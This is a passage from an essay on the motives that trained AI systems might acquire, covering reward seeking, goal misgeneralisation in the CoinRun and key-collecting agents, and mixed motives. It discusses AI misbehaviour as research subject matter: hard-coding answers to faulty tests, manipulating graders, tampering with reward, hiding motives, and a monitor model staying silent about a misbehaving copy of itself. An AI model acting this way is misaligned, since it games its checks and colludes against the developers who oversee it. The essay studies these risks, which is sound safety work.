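These theories suit animals better than language models. A language model's reward usually comes from a grader outside it, so the model's own representations may never drive its learning signal. On Schroeder's theory, such a model might want nothing, even if it planned carefully to get high scores from its grader. For safety, it is more useful to ask what the model would do when the goals it might have call for different actions.

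### What each object of pursuit predicts

The table gives the simplest prediction for each of the four things a trained system might pursue. "The outcome loses its worth" means the system has learned that the outcome is now bad or useless, as when a rat learns that a food makes it ill.

| What the system pursues | Grader and designer disagree | Grading stops | It can reach the reward channel | The outcome loses its worth |
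|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | Does what earns the higher signal | Loses interest, or acts as if grading might continue | Raises the signal directly | Continues if the signal still comes |
| The grader's approval | Sides with the grader | Loses interest, or acts as if a grader might be watching | Leaves the number alone, but may manipulate the grader | Continues if the grader still approves |
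| An outcome that triggers reward | Works for the outcome, whoever wants it | Continues | Leaves it alone, unless using it helps bring about the outcome | Stops |
| No goal, only a learned response | Does what it did in training | Continues | Ignores it, unless the response happens to operate it | Continues until further training changes it |

A disagreement between grader and designer, such as the grader gap in o3, does not separate a system that wants the reward signal from one that wants approval. Giving the system access to the reward channel could separate them, as long as the system believes the access is real. Stopping the grading does not separate a system that wants an outcome from one that repeats a learned response, because both would continue. Devaluing the outcome does, but the experimenter must check that this has not also reduced the reward signal, as devaluing food does in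 rats.

A false belief can also make a model act like a reward seeker. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a hypothetical model that wants to do what its developers want, but loses reward whenever it refuses to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Training might leave this motive unchanged and teach the model that its developers want hard-coded answers. It would then do what the grader rewards, just like a reward seeker. But if the developers convinced it that they did not want hard-coding, it would stop, whereas a reward seeker would continue for as long as hard-coding earned reward.

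### The agent that ran right

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the agent that learned to run right instead of collecting a coin. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which in training was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that moved right and jumped at random. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

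Suppose the agent was pursuing an outcome, namely getting to the right-hand end. The table's row for outcomes then makes four predictions.

1. The grader and the designer agreed in this experiment, because both wanted the agent to get the coin. If a bug had given the points for reaching the wall instead, the agent should have run right all the same, and it would have scored well.
2. Grading had in effect stopped when the coin moved, because the agent was not training on the new levels. It kept running right, as predicted.
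3. Langosco and colleagues did not give the agent access to its reward. It saw only the pixels of the game, so it would presumably have run past a switch that raised its score, unless the switch was in its way.
4. Moving the coin made the right-hand end worthless in points, yet the agent still went there. This looks like a failed prediction, but the agent had not learned that the end was now worthless. A rat in a devaluation test has learned that its food is bad.

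So the experiment rules out a reliable desire for the coin, but it can't distinguish a desire to reach the right-hand end from a learned response of running right. Langosco and colleagues propose drawing this distinction by calculating whether a system's path is more probable if the system is pursuing some goal or if it is following a simple fixed policy. In a small grid world, a policy that still went to the goal's old position after the goal had moved had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A policy that had memorised one route, and got stuck when started somewhere new, had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments like the coin game.

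The agent also had a value function, which helped train its policy. Langosco and colleagues found that this function gave high values to pictures of the end of a level, whether or not the coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. The value function rated the spot just before the wall highest, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

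The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but its value function assigned higher value to the wall, and its policy went right. On Pober's theory, the agent's desire would probably lie in the value function, which predicts reward. But the trained policy chooses actions without using the value function, so the agent's actions need not follow its predictions of reward. Byrnes's planner, by contrast, scores its plans with its value function before acting.

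### Why motives can be mixed

Training requires only that a system's motives together produce behaviour that scores well. In the example of the coding model with three wrong tests out of 100, a model that tries to write correct code can pass all 100, as a reward seeker would, if it also picks up a narrow habit of giving the expected answer whenever it recognises a faulty test. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* allows for this kind of mixture, in which the intended motive produces most of the behaviour and a few unintended ones handle the cases where it would score badly.

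A motive can also be present all the time but rarely affect behavior. A model might always have a motive to pass faulty tests, but nobody would notice it in a task without faulty tests. Testing the model on one kind of task could therefore mislead us about what it would do on another.

Langosco and colleagues produced a mixture of goals in an agent playing a game where it needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen. It did open chests, but it had also come to pursue keys, which had only been a means to opening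 them.

*Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) argues that the way people divide up their options is part of what they value. Old values can therefore survive in how a person frames a choice. The paper describes Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. She no longer cares about separating meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself which to have. The question affects what she eats, since she might choose a different meal if she asked whether she wanted something spicy. Similarly, a model that developers had trained not to care about its grader might still sort its tasks into those that someone will check and those that no one will.

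### Why avoiding reward-seeking is not enough

The coin agent was not seeking reward in any of the usual senses, and it learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. *Reward Function Design* calls this inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralisation, and distinguishes it from specification gaming, which earns a high reward. The coin agent got a low reward because it went to the wrong place. Developers could therefore still have this problem after fixing every flaw in a grader.

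More varied training can help. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more reliably if 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in a new level. However, a little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

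This remedy may have a drawback for a system that knows about reward. Moving the coin around means "go right" no longer scores well, but "get the coin" and "get reward" still do. The coin agent had no evident way to represent reward, so the extra variety favoured the coin. A language model can represent both the coin and reward, so by the selection argument the extra variety might favour seeking reward.

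Removing reward-seeking could also leave a more dangerous motive. Redwood Research expects that if developers used a model that wants reward only for its current episode as a monitor, it would usually report a misbehaving copy of itself. It would gain nothing by protecting the copy, and might lose reward if the developers were checking. A model that wanted influence over the deployed system might stay silent, because reporting the copy could lead developers to withdraw them both. Training against a model's attempts to take control of its reward may only teach it to hide its motives. But if developers don't train against them, they must either use a model they know is misaligned or risk falling behind their competitors.
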